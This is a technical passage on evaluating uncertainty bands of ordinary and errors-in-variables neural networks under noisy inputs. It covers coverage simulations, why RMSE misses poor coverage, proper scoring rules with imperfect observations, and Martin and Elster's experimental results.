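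1. Choose the function g, the distribution of the true inputs, and the noise levels σx and σy. The figures below use the running example, with σx = 0.1 and σy = 0.2.
2. Generate a training set. Draw true inputs, add input noise to get the readings x, and add output noise to g(ζ) to get the labels y. Keep only the pairs (x, y).
3. Train the network on these pairs.
4. Draw test pairs (ζ, x), each consisting of a new true input and a noisy reading of it.
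5. Give the network x alone and form the band m(x) ± 1.96u(x).
6. Check whether the band contains g(ζ). Record a hit or a miss, and the width of the band.
7. Divide the number of hits by the number of checks.
8. Return to step 2 with new random numbers. After k rounds, report the average coverage and its standard error.

To compare an ordinary network with an EiV network, we can train both on the same pairs and test both on the same readings. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend this because an unlucky data set then affects both methods alike, which makes the difference between them less noisy.

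For the running example, the coverage is easy to work out in advance. Away from the ends of the range, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of 0.102, the same as the EiV network's u, so the EiV band covers the ground truth 95% of the time. The ordinary band extends only 0.039 to either side of the prediction, so it covers the ground truth 30% of the time.

### What to redraw

The simplest choice is to keep one trained network and one true input and redraw only the reading, as if measuring the same bath repeatedly with the same kind of thermometer. The fraction of hits is that network's pointwise coverage at that temperature. Martin and Elster plotted this coverage for true inputs along a whole curve and found that both of their networks failed at a peak.

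Redrawing ζ and x together gives the network's average coverage, which depends on the mix of true inputs as well as on the network. If more test inputs come from a region where coverage is high, average coverage rises even though the network is the same.

Neither choice tests the procedure that produced the network. To test the procedure, the experimenter has to redraw the training data and retrain. Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021) did this in a benchmark with exact inputs. After each retraining, they checked whether the error at each test input was smaller than 1.96 times the stated uncertainty. Because the inputs were exact, there was no reading to redraw, and each retrained network gave a single hit or miss per input.

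Retraining matters more when the band is mostly epistemic than when it mostly reflects input noise. Suppose the inputs are exact and the band is purely epistemic, extending 0.039 to either side. The band then covers the truth at every input if the network's curve is 0.02 too high everywhere, but at none if the curve is 0.04 too high, so only an average over many networks can equal 95%. With the running example's input noise, the EiV bands of the same two networks cover the ground truth 95.0% and 93.7% of the time, because the random error in each reading is much larger than the error in the curve. A single network therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of coverage when input noise dominates.

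In some programs, a new random seed changes only the starting weights, the order of the examples and the dropout pattern, not the training set, so repeated runs miss the variation between data sets. In the code that Martin and Elster published, Martin notes that averaging over 10 seeds accounts for repeated sampling only indirectly, though it works decently for simulated data.

### Pointwise and average coverage

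Suppose a band covers the ground truth 100% of the time at half of the inputs and 90% of the time at the other half. Its average coverage is 95%. But if a factory runs its baths only at temperatures in the second half, the band will miss the ground truth twice as often as a 95% band should.

The gap can be much larger. *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals* (Huang, Lam and Zhang) describes an outcome that is always 0 for 95% of inputs and random between 0 and 1 for the rest. The narrowest band with 95% average coverage has zero width and is at 0 for every input, so its coverage is 100% for the first group of inputs and 0% for the second.

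Sluijterman and colleagues therefore want correct coverage at every input, and they measure deviations with a Brier score, the average squared difference between pointwise coverage and the nominal level. The score equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of coverage across inputs. In the half-and-half example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.05² = 0.0025. With 100 runs, each giving one hit or miss per input, even a perfect band would score about 0.0005 by chance.

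In one of their simulations, the noise in the labels grew towards the ends of the input range. They compared dropout with a bootstrap ensemble, in which each network trains on a random resample of the data. The ensemble assumed constant noise. Its average coverage was slightly closer to the nominal 90%, but its Brier score was ten times as high (0.011 against 0.0011). Its bands were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

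With noisy inputs, correct coverage at every input can mean correct coverage at each true input ζ or at each reading x. In the earlier example, where the true inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the EiV band with the matching normal prior covers the ground truth for exactly 95% of the parts with any given reading x. Among parts with the same true input ζ, it covers 96% at ζ = 0, 92% at ζ = 0.6 and 86% at ζ = 0.9. Coverage falls because the prediction, 0.9x, is too low on average for large true inputs.

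Low pointwise coverage at a rare, extreme ζ is therefore not necessarily a defect in the band. Plotting coverage against x as well as ζ helps show whether it is. If coverage is 95% at every reading x, the band's coverage is as good as the available information allows.

A stricter standard requires a band to contain the whole curve at once. *Forecasting Without Full Identification* (2026) predicts the growth of blood clots from a few noisy measurements. Recalibrating its bands for the noise often brought average coverage back to about 90%, the nominal level, but did not ensure that the bands contained entire growth curves.

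### Why one test set is not enough

Most papers on neural networks measure coverage by splitting one data set, training on the larger part and counting how many of the remaining labels fall inside the network's bands. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that this measures average coverage at best, and does so from only a single draw.

They demonstrated the problem with a method that is known to be correct. They fitted a straight line to 25 points, computed an 80% band for new labels from textbook theory, and counted how many of 500 test points fell inside it. Over 500 repetitions of the whole experiment, the fraction inside the band ranged from 58% to 92%. A researcher who ran the experiment only once could have concluded that a correct band was badly overconfident.

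For bands on the function itself, the coverage measured in a single experiment can be even further from 95%. If the model is a line through the origin, y = ax, only the slope is uncertain. When the interval for the slope contains the true a, the band contains the true line at every x. Otherwise, it misses the line everywhere except at the origin. A perfect 95% method therefore has 100% coverage in 95 experiments out of 100 and 0% in the other five.

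A neural network's coverage can vary from one training run to the next. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) predicts how sand responds to loads. On one simulated data set, the 95% intervals of five retrained networks had coverage between 68% and 100%, with a median of 90%.

Sluijterman and colleagues also argue that covering the labels well is no evidence that a method's bands cover the function well. They ran one simulation 100 times, with 1,000 training points in each run. Both the bootstrap and dropout covered close to the intended share of labels in every run. But at some inputs their 80% bands for the function contained the true value in all 100 runs, and at others they almost never did.

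In the running example, the variance of a new label is 0.0504, of which only 0.0004 is epistemic. If a network's epistemic standard deviation is half the correct value, its coverage of labels drops from 95.0% to 94.9%, which no realistic experiment would detect. But its coverage of E[y|x], the function that an ordinary network learns, drops from 95% to 67%.

Measuring coverage on test labels can even make the worse method look better. When Sluijterman and colleagues left a gap in the training data, dropout's 80% intervals covered 83% of test labels and the bootstrap's covered 75%. But the bootstrap's bands for the function widened in the gap, as they should, while dropout's narrowed.

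### How many runs

If k independent runs each give one hit or miss, and the true coverage is p, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(p(1 − p)/k)

With p = 0.95 and k = 50, the standard error is about 0.03. A measured coverage of 90% would then be less than two standard errors from 95%, so it would be weak evidence of a fault. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 475 runs, and Morris and colleagues calculate that reducing it to 0.005 takes 1,900.

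At one hour per run, as for Martin and Elster's largest simulated problem, 475 runs would occupy a graphics card for about 20 days. Some questions need fewer runs. Fifty are plenty to distinguish 30% coverage from 95%, but not to decide which of two methods is better if their coverage is 93% and 95%.

It is tempting to avoid the cost by testing one network on 1,000 points and setting k = 1,000. However, all 1,000 bands come from the same fitted curve. If the curve is too high around ζ = 0.4, the bands for all test points in that region are off in the same direction, and a miss at one point makes a miss at its neighbors more likely. If the hits at any two test points have correlation ρ, then n points carry as much information as

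n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 points are worth about 20. The formula with k = 1,000 would give a standard error of 0.007, when the correct figure is about 0.05.

The safe approach is to treat each trained network as one observation and compute its coverage over all of its test points. The standard error of the mean coverage is then the standard deviation of the k results divided by √k. It is usually smaller than √(p(1 − p)/k), so fewer than 475 trainings may be enough for a standard error of 0.01. The two are equal in the worst case, when every network's coverage is either 100% or 0%, as with the line through the origin.

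The spread between networks is worth reporting separately, as *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) does, because a user will normally have only one network. Reporting any measure of simulation error would be better than common practice. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from a 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention the standard errors of their results.

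### All nominal levels, and the width of the band

A 95% band can have the right overall coverage even when the predicted standard deviation is wrong at every input. Suppose a network predicts the same standard deviation everywhere. At 90% of inputs, the standard deviation of its actual errors is half the predicted value. At the other 10%, perhaps near a sharp peak, it is 2.9 times the predicted value. The network's 95% band then covers the ground truth 95% of the time, but its 50% band covers it 76% of the time and its 99% band only 96%.

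To catch this, plot coverage against every nominal level from 0 to 1. It takes no further training. For each test pair, compute the error in units of the stated standard deviation:

|g(ζ) − m(x)| / u(x)

The coverage at any level is the share of these values below the corresponding multiplier, which is 0.67 for 50%, 1.28 for 80%, 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. A correct band gives the diagonal. As *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) explains, a curve below the diagonal means that the bands are too narrow, and a curve above it means that they are wider than necessary. In the running example, the ordinary network is far below the diagonal throughout:

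| Nominal level | Ordinary band | EiV band |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 95% | 30% | 95% |
| 99% | 39% | 99% |

Some researchers reduce the plot to the area between the curve and the diagonal. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), an area of zero means a calibrated method, a positive area a cautious one, and a negative area an overconfident one. A single number makes it easier to compare many methods, but the plot is still needed because a curve that crosses the diagonal can also have an area of zero.

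Interpreting coverage at any level also requires knowing the average width of the bands. In the running example, the ground truth always lies between −1 and 1, so a band from −1 to 1 covers it every time without using the thermometer. That band is 2 units wide, compared with 0.40 for the EiV band.

Widening the bands is an easy way to improve coverage, but it sometimes makes the predictions less accurate. *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* uses a network to correct coarse simulations that take little compute. Adding noise to the network's inputs widened its bands, so they covered the true trajectories more often, but it also made the average predictions less accurate.

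The interval score is the width of the band plus a penalty for each miss, proportional to the distance between the target and the nearest edge. Lower scores are better. In *Forecasting Without Full Identification*, three methods had almost the same coverage on noise-free data, between 90.5% and 91.3%, but their interval scores were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.49.

When coverage is too low, the band may be too narrow or in the wrong place. Morris and colleagues suggest separating the two causes by also counting how often the band contains the method's own average prediction. For a noisy input, this is the average over new readings and retrained networks with ζ held fixed. If, at a peak, the band contains this average 95% of the time but contains g(ζ) only 60% of the time, its width is about right and its center is biased.

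### Common mistakes and their symptoms

Because the running example's correct answers are known, it is possible to work out what each of the usual programming mistakes would do to them. The figures are for a nominal level of 95%, away from the ends of the range and averaged over many trained networks:

| What the program does | Ordinary band | EiV band |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure | 30% | 95% |
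| Feeds the network ζ instead of x | 95% | 100% |
| Checks against g(x) instead of g(ζ) | 95% | 100% |
| Checks against y instead of g(ζ) | 14% | 63% |
| Includes output noise in the band | 100% | 100% |
| Simulates input noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 92% | 100% |
| Forgets to rescale σx | 30% | 77% |

Feeding the network ζ is the most misleading mistake, because it makes the ordinary network look perfect and the EiV network look far too cautious. Checking against g(x) has the same effect. Increasing σx and retraining reveals either mistake. If the ordinary network's coverage of the ground truth does not fall, the input noise is not affecting the check.

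Using the true inputs is legitimate when the question is how well a network has learned g. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, scored predictions from both noisy and true inputs on 100 simulated data sets per setting. With five noisy inputs, their model, which corrects for input noise, was about as accurate as the standard version when both received noisy readings. When both received the true inputs, their model was more accurate, and its advantage grew with the noise level in the training data. An experimenter who reports only the true-input results will overstate how much the correction helps someone who has only noisy readings.

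Checking coverage against the label instead of the ground truth makes a correct EiV band look like a failure. A sign of this mistake is that coverage depends strongly on σy in the test data. If the trained network is held fixed, noisier test labels should not change coverage of the ground truth.

The 0.01 in the table comes from confusing a variance with a standard deviation. Some software expects one and some the other, and Morris and colleagues have seen several good programmers make this mistake. As a check, the standard deviation of x − ζ in a large simulated sample should equal σx.

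The last row is about units. Programmers often divide the inputs by their standard deviation, about 0.59 in the running example, before training. This raises the standard deviation of the input noise from 0.1 to 0.17, so a program that still draws candidates with 0.1 makes the EiV band too narrow.

If part of the program resets the random seed in every round, the k networks may be identical. The average does not reveal this problem, but the standard error will be suspiciously close to zero. Morris and colleagues advise setting the seed once, at the beginning, and saving the generator's state before each round so that a failed round can be reproduced. Failed rounds must also be reported, because the data sets on which training fails are probably atypical. If 5 networks out of 100 fail to train and the rest cover 95%, counting the failures as misses lowers coverage to about 90%.

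Finally, the experimenter may give the method information that its users will not have. An EiV network in a simulation usually receives the exact σx, but a factory may have only a rough figure for its thermometer. If the network is given 0.08 when the real value is 0.1, coverage in the running example falls from 95% to 89%. Choosing the dropout rate that brings coverage of g(ζ) closest to 95% is a subtler form of the same mistake. It typically gives good coverage at the noise level used for tuning and worse coverage at others, so the experimenter should choose the dropout rate from x and y alone and keep it fixed while σx varies.

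## Why RMSE does not register poor coverage

In the running example, the ordinary network's band covers the ground truth 30% of the time and the EiV network's band 95% of the time, but both networks have an RMSE of 0.2245. With more training data, the ordinary network's RMSE improves while its coverage gets worse.

### What the squared error contains

Let m(x) be the prediction of either network. Its error against a test label is

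y − m(x) = εy + (g(ζ) − m(x))

Squaring this and averaging over test cases gives two squared terms and a cross term. The gauge's error on a new part averages zero and is independent of the bath, the thermometer and the trained network, so the cross term vanishes. This leaves

RMSE² = σy² + E[(g(ζ) − m(x))²]

This holds only for labels that the network did not train on. A network partly fits the gauge errors in its training labels, so its RMSE on those labels is too low.

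The error against the ground truth has a part that no network can remove and a part that depends on the network:

RMSE² = σy² + E[Var[g(ζ)|x]] + E[(E[g(ζ)|x] − m(x))²]

In the running example, away from the ends of the range, the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0504, so the RMSE is 0.2245. Only the last term depends on the network, and it is less than 1% of the total. A perfect predictor would have an RMSE of 0.2236. With 100 test labels, the standard error of a measured RMSE is about 0.016, which is 18 times the difference between these two RMSEs.

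The band's standard deviation u appears in none of these terms.

### What coverage depends on

Suppose the error against the ground truth, g(ζ) − m(x), is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The band m(x) ± 1.96u contains the ground truth whenever the error is smaller than 1.96u, which is 1.96u/s standard deviations. Therefore

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 u/s) − 1

Coverage depends on the ratio of the stated error u to the actual error s, while RMSE depends on the actual error and the output noise. If u is half of s, coverage is 67%, whether s is a micrometre or a metre.

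The table shows the formula's results for the running example and for the same example with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.005 instead of 0.02. If epistemic uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this reduction requires 16 times as much data, or 6,400 training points instead of 400.

| | Ordinary, 400 points | EiV, 400 points | Ordinary, 6,400 points | EiV, 6,400 points |
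|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error s | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Stated error u | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| RMSE against labels | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2237 | 0.2237 |
| Coverage of the ground truth | 30% | 95% | 8% | 95% |

The extra data slightly improved the ordinary network's predictions but reduced its coverage from 30% to 8%. Someone who tracked only RMSE would miss the drop in coverage. With unlimited data, the network's RMSE would reach 0.2236 and its coverage would be zero, because u shrinks towards zero while s cannot fall below the 0.1 that comes from the thermometer.

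The formula assumes that errors average zero, but they don't where a network misses a peak. Suppose the predictions are 0.2 too low at 5% of inputs and otherwise behave as before. This adds 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 to the mean squared error. RMSE rises by only 2%, from 0.2245 to 0.2289, because the errors at the other 95% of inputs are unchanged. At the affected inputs, however, even the EiV band covers the ground truth only half the time.

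### Why both networks make the same predictions

An ordinary network approaches E[g(ζ)|x], the average outcome for each reading x. An EiV network learns a function fθ and then averages it over candidate true inputs. If fθ equals g and the candidates have the right distribution given x, that average is also E[g(ζ)|x].

For example, if g(ζ) = ζ² and σx = 0.1, the ordinary network learns x² + 0.01 from the labels, away from the ends of the range. The EiV network learns ζ² and averages it over candidates drawn from N(x, 0.01), which also gives x² + 0.01. At a reading of 0.5, the squared candidates have a standard deviation of about 0.10 around that average, which the EiV network includes in u but the ordinary network does not compute.

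The predictions can agree even if the assumed distribution is wrong, because training pulls m(x) towards the average label either way. In the earlier example with normally distributed true inputs, the flat prior and the correct prior both led to the prediction 0.90x. The predictions stop agreeing when no function the network can learn gives the right averages. For instance, if the assumed σx is far too large, averaging over the candidates flattens every sharp feature and RMSE rises, so RMSE can help rule out a bad σx.

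A model that recovers g but doesn't average it over the possible true inputs can have a worse RMSE than one that ignores input noise. McCoy and colleagues use this to explain why their tree model gained so little accuracy on noisy readings. One of their test functions jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With their noise levels, a reading of −0.05 comes from a true input above zero about 32% of the time. A model that has learned the jump and treats the reading as the true input predicts −1. Excluding output noise, the expected squared error of that prediction is 1.27, compared with 0.87 for the conditional mean, −0.36.

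### Why coverage of labels looks normal too

A researcher who distrusts RMSE might check how often the total uncertainty covers the test labels. In the running example both networks pass:

| Variance | Ordinary network | EiV network |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Input noise | none | 0.01 |
| Output noise | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.0504 | 0.0504 |

The ordinary network's output-noise term already includes the thermometer's noise, so its total is correct. Both networks' label bands extend 0.44 on either side of the prediction and cover 95% of new labels. Martin and Elster also found label coverage close to 95% for both of their networks. If the input noise were counted twice, as in their final version, the EiV network's label coverage in the running example would rise only to about 97%.

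The match is exact here because the function has the same slope everywhere. For g(ζ) = ζ² with σx = σy = 0.1, the variance of labels around their average is 0.010 at a reading of 0 and 0.036 at a reading of 0.8. An ordinary network with one constant noise term would estimate a variance of about 0.024. If we ignore epistemic uncertainty, its 95% band would cover nearly 100% of labels at 0 and 89% at 0.8. Its average label coverage would still be about 94%, so only a plot of coverage against x would reveal the problem. A network that estimates a separate noise level for each input, like those of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, could correct the label band everywhere, but it would still have no separate term for input noise.

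### Scores that include the width of the band

Statisticians have developed scores for evaluating a whole predicted distribution instead of just its center. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) presents them as a way to extend model comparison beyond point predictions. The standard reference is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007).

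A scoring rule turns a predicted distribution and an outcome into a number, and here lower is better. A rule is *proper* if no prediction has a lower expected score than the true distribution of the outcome, and *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a higher expected score. The squared error of the predicted mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean ties for the best score. The ordinary and EiV networks tie in this way.

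Adding the stated variance to the squared error does not fix this. Gneiting and Raftery show that the resulting score, the predictive model choice criterion, is improper because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating zero variance. In the running example, with the ground truth as the target, the ordinary network would score 0.0108 and the EiV network 0.0208. Lower is better, so the ordinary network would get the better score even though its band has only 30% coverage.

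Three proper scores are in common use. In the formulas below, t is the target.

The **log score** is −log p(t), the negative log-likelihood of the target under the predicted distribution. For a normal prediction it equals

log u + (t − m)²/(2u²) + ½ log 2π

The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) is the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution F and a step from 0 to 1 at the target, added up over all values z:

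∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ t})² dz

The CRPS can also be written as E|Z − t| − ½E|Z − Z′|, where Z and Z′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. It has the same units as the target and equals the absolute error when the prediction has no spread.

The **interval score** needs only the two ends of a band, L and U. For a nominal level of 1 − α it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance from the target to the band, or zero if the band covers it)

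For a 95% band, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance between the ground truth and the band adds 40 to the score. In the running example, the ordinary band is 0.078 wide and the ground truth lies on average 0.048 outside it, counting the distance as zero when the band contains the ground truth. Its expected score is 0.078 + 40 × 0.048, or about 2.00. The EiV band is 0.40 wide, but the average distance is 0.0019, so its expected score is 0.48.

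All three scores identify the better band when the target is the ground truth:

| Expected score | Ordinary, 400 points | EiV, 400 points | Ordinary, 6,400 points | EiV, 6,400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 10.0 | −0.86 | 196 | −0.88 |
| CRPS | 0.072 | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.056 |
| 95% interval score | 2.00 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 0.47 |

With more data, the ordinary network gets worse on every one of these scores, although its RMSE improves.

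The scores differ greatly in how heavily they penalize a band that is too narrow. The ordinary network's CRPS with 400 points is only 25% higher than the EiV network's, while its log score is enormous and grows about twentyfold with more data. Gneiting and Raftery found a milder difference in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, which came from five runs of a weather model whose spread was too small. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied each forecast's standard deviation by a common factor and looked for the factor with the best average score. The best factor was 2.41 under the log score and 1.62 under the CRPS. They attribute the higher factor to a few forecasts with almost no spread, which the log score penalizes severely, and recommend the CRPS because it is less sensitive to such extremes.

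Organizers of the FluSight influenza-forecasting challenge limited this penalty by setting a floor of −10 on the log score, where higher is better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this makes the score improper. In the running example, such a floor would hide most of the damage from adding data to the ordinary network.

The interval score and the CRPS are closely related. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that the CRPS combines performance at all quantiles, while the interval score uses only the two at the ends of the band. The interval score is the more direct measure for someone who will use only the 95% band.

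It also adds information when coverage is already correct. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose noise level depends on its current value and compared three kinds of 95% prediction interval, with 100,000 intervals of each kind. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%:

| Interval | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution given the current value | 4.00 | 9.55 |
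| The same interval every time | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Designed for the smallest average width | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest interval performed worse than the one based on the true distribution because it shrinks to a single point when the series is least predictable.

### The same scores on labels

With real data, researchers have to compute these scores on labels. In the running example, both networks predict the same normal distribution for the label, with a variance of 0.0504. Every scoring rule therefore gives them the same score, including the log score (−0.07), CRPS (0.127) and interval score (1.05).

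The EiV network could not learn σx by itself for the same reason. Its loss is a log score on labels, apart from a penalty on large weights, and minimizing the log score is the same as maximizing the likelihood, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out.

When the slope varies, labels do contain some information about the difference. In the example with g(ζ) = ζ², the ordinary network with constant noise has an expected log score 0.064 worse than an EiV network with the correct σy. A few hundred test labels would usually be enough to detect this. But an ordinary network with a separate noise level for each input could match the EiV network's score without improving its band for the ground truth.

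Scoring a band for the ground truth on labels is worse than uninformative, because it can reverse the ranking. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that when observations contain errors, proper scores reward good forecasts of the observations instead of good forecasts of the truth. The EiV network's band for the ground truth and the wider band for labels show the effect:

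| 95% interval score | Scored on the ground truth | Scored on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Band for the ground truth, ±0.20 | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| Band for labels, ±0.44 | 0.88 | 1.05 |

A researcher who used labels to choose between the two would pick a band more than twice as wide as the engineer needs. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, write that few studies of forecast evaluation have dealt with errors in the data used to check the forecasts.

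There are corrections for someone who knows σy. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give Ferro's corrected log score for a normal prediction:

log u + ((y − m)² − σy²)/(2u²) + ½ log 2π

Subtracting σy² removes the gauge's average contribution to the squared error, so the corrected score has the same expected value as the score against the ground truth. In the running example, the corrected score uses only labels and is 10.0 for the ordinary band and −0.86 for the EiV band. Individual scores vary widely, so it takes about 250 test labels for the difference between the bands to reach two standard errors.

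The value of σy must come from the gauge, not from the network's residuals. If a researcher subtracts the ordinary network's fitted variance of 0.05 instead of 0.04, the expected scores become −2.49 for the ordinary band and −1.34 for the EiV band, so the wrong band gets the better score.

Naveau and Bessac propose another correction with the same expected value as Ferro's but less random variation. They replace the score against the unknown truth with its average over all true values that could have produced the label. When the observation error is as large as the spread of the true values and the forecast has the right center, this score has one-sixteenth the variance of Ferro's. But the method requires the distribution of the true values. To test the bands here, the researcher would have to know how g(ζ) is distributed around the prediction, and the two networks give different estimates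 of that distribution.

Another option is to add the gauge's noise to the prediction before scoring it, as *Properization* (2018) suggests. The ordinary network's predictive distribution then has a variance of 0.0004 + 0.04 = 0.0404, and the EiV network's has 0.0504, which matches the labels. The EiV network wins only narrowly, with an interval score of 1.05 against the ordinary network's 1.07, because gauge noise now makes up most of each variance. With the log score, it takes about 700 labels for the difference to reach two standard errors. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) adds that a score can be proper in this sense and still rank forecasts wrongly if their test data have different noise levels. Ferro's correction avoids this problem, so it is better for comparing factories whose gauges differ in precision.

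### What RMSE is still good for

Good coverage does not require good predictions. In the running example, a network that always predicts 0, with a band from −0.95 to 0.95, covers the ground truth exactly 95% of the time. But its RMSE is 0.61 instead of 0.22, which shows that its predictions are poor. RMSE is also the right measure for someone who needs only the average outcome at each reading, like the purchasing department in the coating example.

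RMSE is more informative about a band when compared with the stated uncertainty. In Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts, the RMSE was 3.30 millibars and the typical stated standard deviation was 2.13, so the errors were 1.55 times as large as the forecasts implied. If that ratio held for every forecast, a nominal 90% interval would have 71% coverage according to the coverage formula. But the ratio is an average, and some forecasts had far too little spread, so Gneiting and Raftery had to widen the 90% intervals by a factor of 2.11 to reach nominal coverage.

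For noisy inputs, this comparison has to use the right pair of numbers. The RMSE against labels matches the total uncertainty of both networks, so that ratio is 1 and reveals nothing. If σy is known from the gauge, the decomposition gives the typical error against the ground truth:

s = √(RMSE² − σy²) = √(0.0504 − 0.04) = 0.102

This is five times the ordinary network's stated 0.02 and equal to the EiV network's 0.102. The subtraction requires a large test set because a small difference between two larger numbers is hard to estimate precisely. With 100 test labels, the estimate of s² is 0.0104 with a standard error of 0.007. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.0007.

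## What the experiments found

Martin and Elster tested their method twice, with different functions and settings. The 2021 version used two simulated functions, with 20 training runs for each, and two real data sets. The final version used four other simulated functions and nine real data sets, with ten runs for each.

### The 2021 experiments

The first function is a one-dimensional curve that Martin and Elster call a "Mexican hat":

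g(ζ) = (1 − 16ζ²) exp(−8ζ²)

The first function has a peak of 1 at ζ = 0, with a trough on either side, and is nearly flat towards −1 and 1. The dataset for it had 300 points. The second function takes five inputs and is a polynomial with random coefficients, multiplied by exp(−sin(5|ζ|²)), where |ζ| is the length of the input vector. Its dataset had 100,000 points. In both cases σy was 0.30, and dropout switched off half of the units at each step.

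| Function | σx | RMSE, ordinary | RMSE, EiV | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, EiV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 90% | 97% |
| Mexican hat | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 82% | 93% |
| Mexican hat | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 72% | 91% |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 80% | 96% |
| Five inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 63% | 92% |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 42% | 79% |

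Coverage here is how often a nominal 95% band contains the ground truth, and RMSE measures error against noisy labels. Martin and Elster report only as many digits as the variation between runs supports, so the gaps in coverage are not due to chance.

On the Mexican hat, neither network's RMSE could have been much lower. A predictor that output the exact average label for every reading would have an RMSE of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.38 at the three noise levels, and both networks were within 0.02 of that. Yet at σx = 0.10, the ordinary band missed the ground truth three times as often as the EiV band.

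At the lowest noise level, the ordinary network's coverage was 90%, surprisingly high compared with the 30% in the running example. By the coverage formula, its stated uncertainty was about 84% of the actual error, compared with 20% in the running example. With only 300 noisy points and half the units switched off, the dropout spread was probably wide enough to make up for much of the missing input noise. At σx = 0.10 the spread was no longer wide enough, and the stated uncertainty fell to 55% of the actual error.

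For the function with five inputs, the network with the worse RMSE had the better coverage at every noise level. At σx = 0.10, subtracting the output noise from the squared RMSE gives a typical error against the ground truth of 0.80 for the EiV network and 0.74 for the ordinary one. The EiV network's error was about 7% larger, but its band covered the ground truth 79% of the time, compared with 42% for the ordinary network's band.

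But 79% is far below 95%. If the errors were roughly normal, the EiV network's stated uncertainty was about two-thirds of its actual error. Martin and Elster do not explain the shortfall, but the shape of the function may be the reason. If the true inputs were spread between −1 and 1 in each dimension, as they were for the Mexican hat, input noise of 0.10 would typically shift the sine wave in the exponent by a fifth of a full cycle. Averaging over shifts of that size leaves less than half of the wave's height, and the EiV network would have to reconstruct the full wave from this flattened data.

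If it reconstructed only part of the wave, that would explain both its low coverage and its high RMSE. The learned function would be too flat, so its outputs would vary too little across the candidate inputs, which lowers coverage. Averaging over the candidates would also smooth the function further, which raises RMSE.

### The missed peak

Martin and Elster also measured pointwise coverage along the Mexican hat curve at σx = 0.07. The EiV band did substantially better almost everywhere, but neither network captured the peak correctly, a failure that is not visible in the averages.

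Averaging over input noise does lower a peak. If an EiV network had learned g perfectly and received a reading of exactly 0, its prediction would be

(1 + 16σx²)^(−3/2) = 0.89

at σx = 0.07, which is 0.11 below the true value of 1. Real readings of a true input at 0 also scatter to either side, where the curve is lower. This doubles the noise variance in the calculation, so the average prediction is

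(1 + 32σx²)^(−3/2) = 0.80

The predicted peak is therefore 0.20 too low even with a perfect g.

However, this cannot be why the EiV band missed the peak, because the same spread of candidates that lowers the prediction also widens the band. For a reading of 0, the candidates' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the band's upper edge is at 1.16. Across all the readings that a true input of 0 can produce, the band of a network that had learned g would contain the peak about 99% of the time. Even if the network had learned the smoothed curve, which peaks at 0.89, the band's upper edge at a reading of 0 would be 1.03.

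So the networks' curves must have been lower still. That is plausible, since only about 30 of the 300 points lie within 0.1 of the peak, each label has noise of 0.30, and heavy dropout favors smooth functions. An EiV band accounts for uncertainty about where on the curve the true input lies, but it can't compensate for a curve with the wrong shape unless the epistemic part happens to be large enough.

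### Four simulated functions in the final version

For the final version, Martin and Elster chose simpler functions, each with one input. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, approximates how much the input noise changes the outcome. It is the function's typical slope (the root mean square over the range) multiplied by σx.

| Data set | g(ζ) | Range of ζ | Points | σx | σy | Effect of input noise |
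|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ζ | −1 to 1 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic | ζ² | −1 to 1 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cubic | ζ³ | −1 to 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sine | ζ + sin(2πζ) + sin(4πζ) | −0.2 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Input noise has the largest effect in the sine data, even though σx is smallest there, because the function is steep. It moves the outcome about 40 times as much as output noise does in the sine data, and half as much as output noise does in the linear data.

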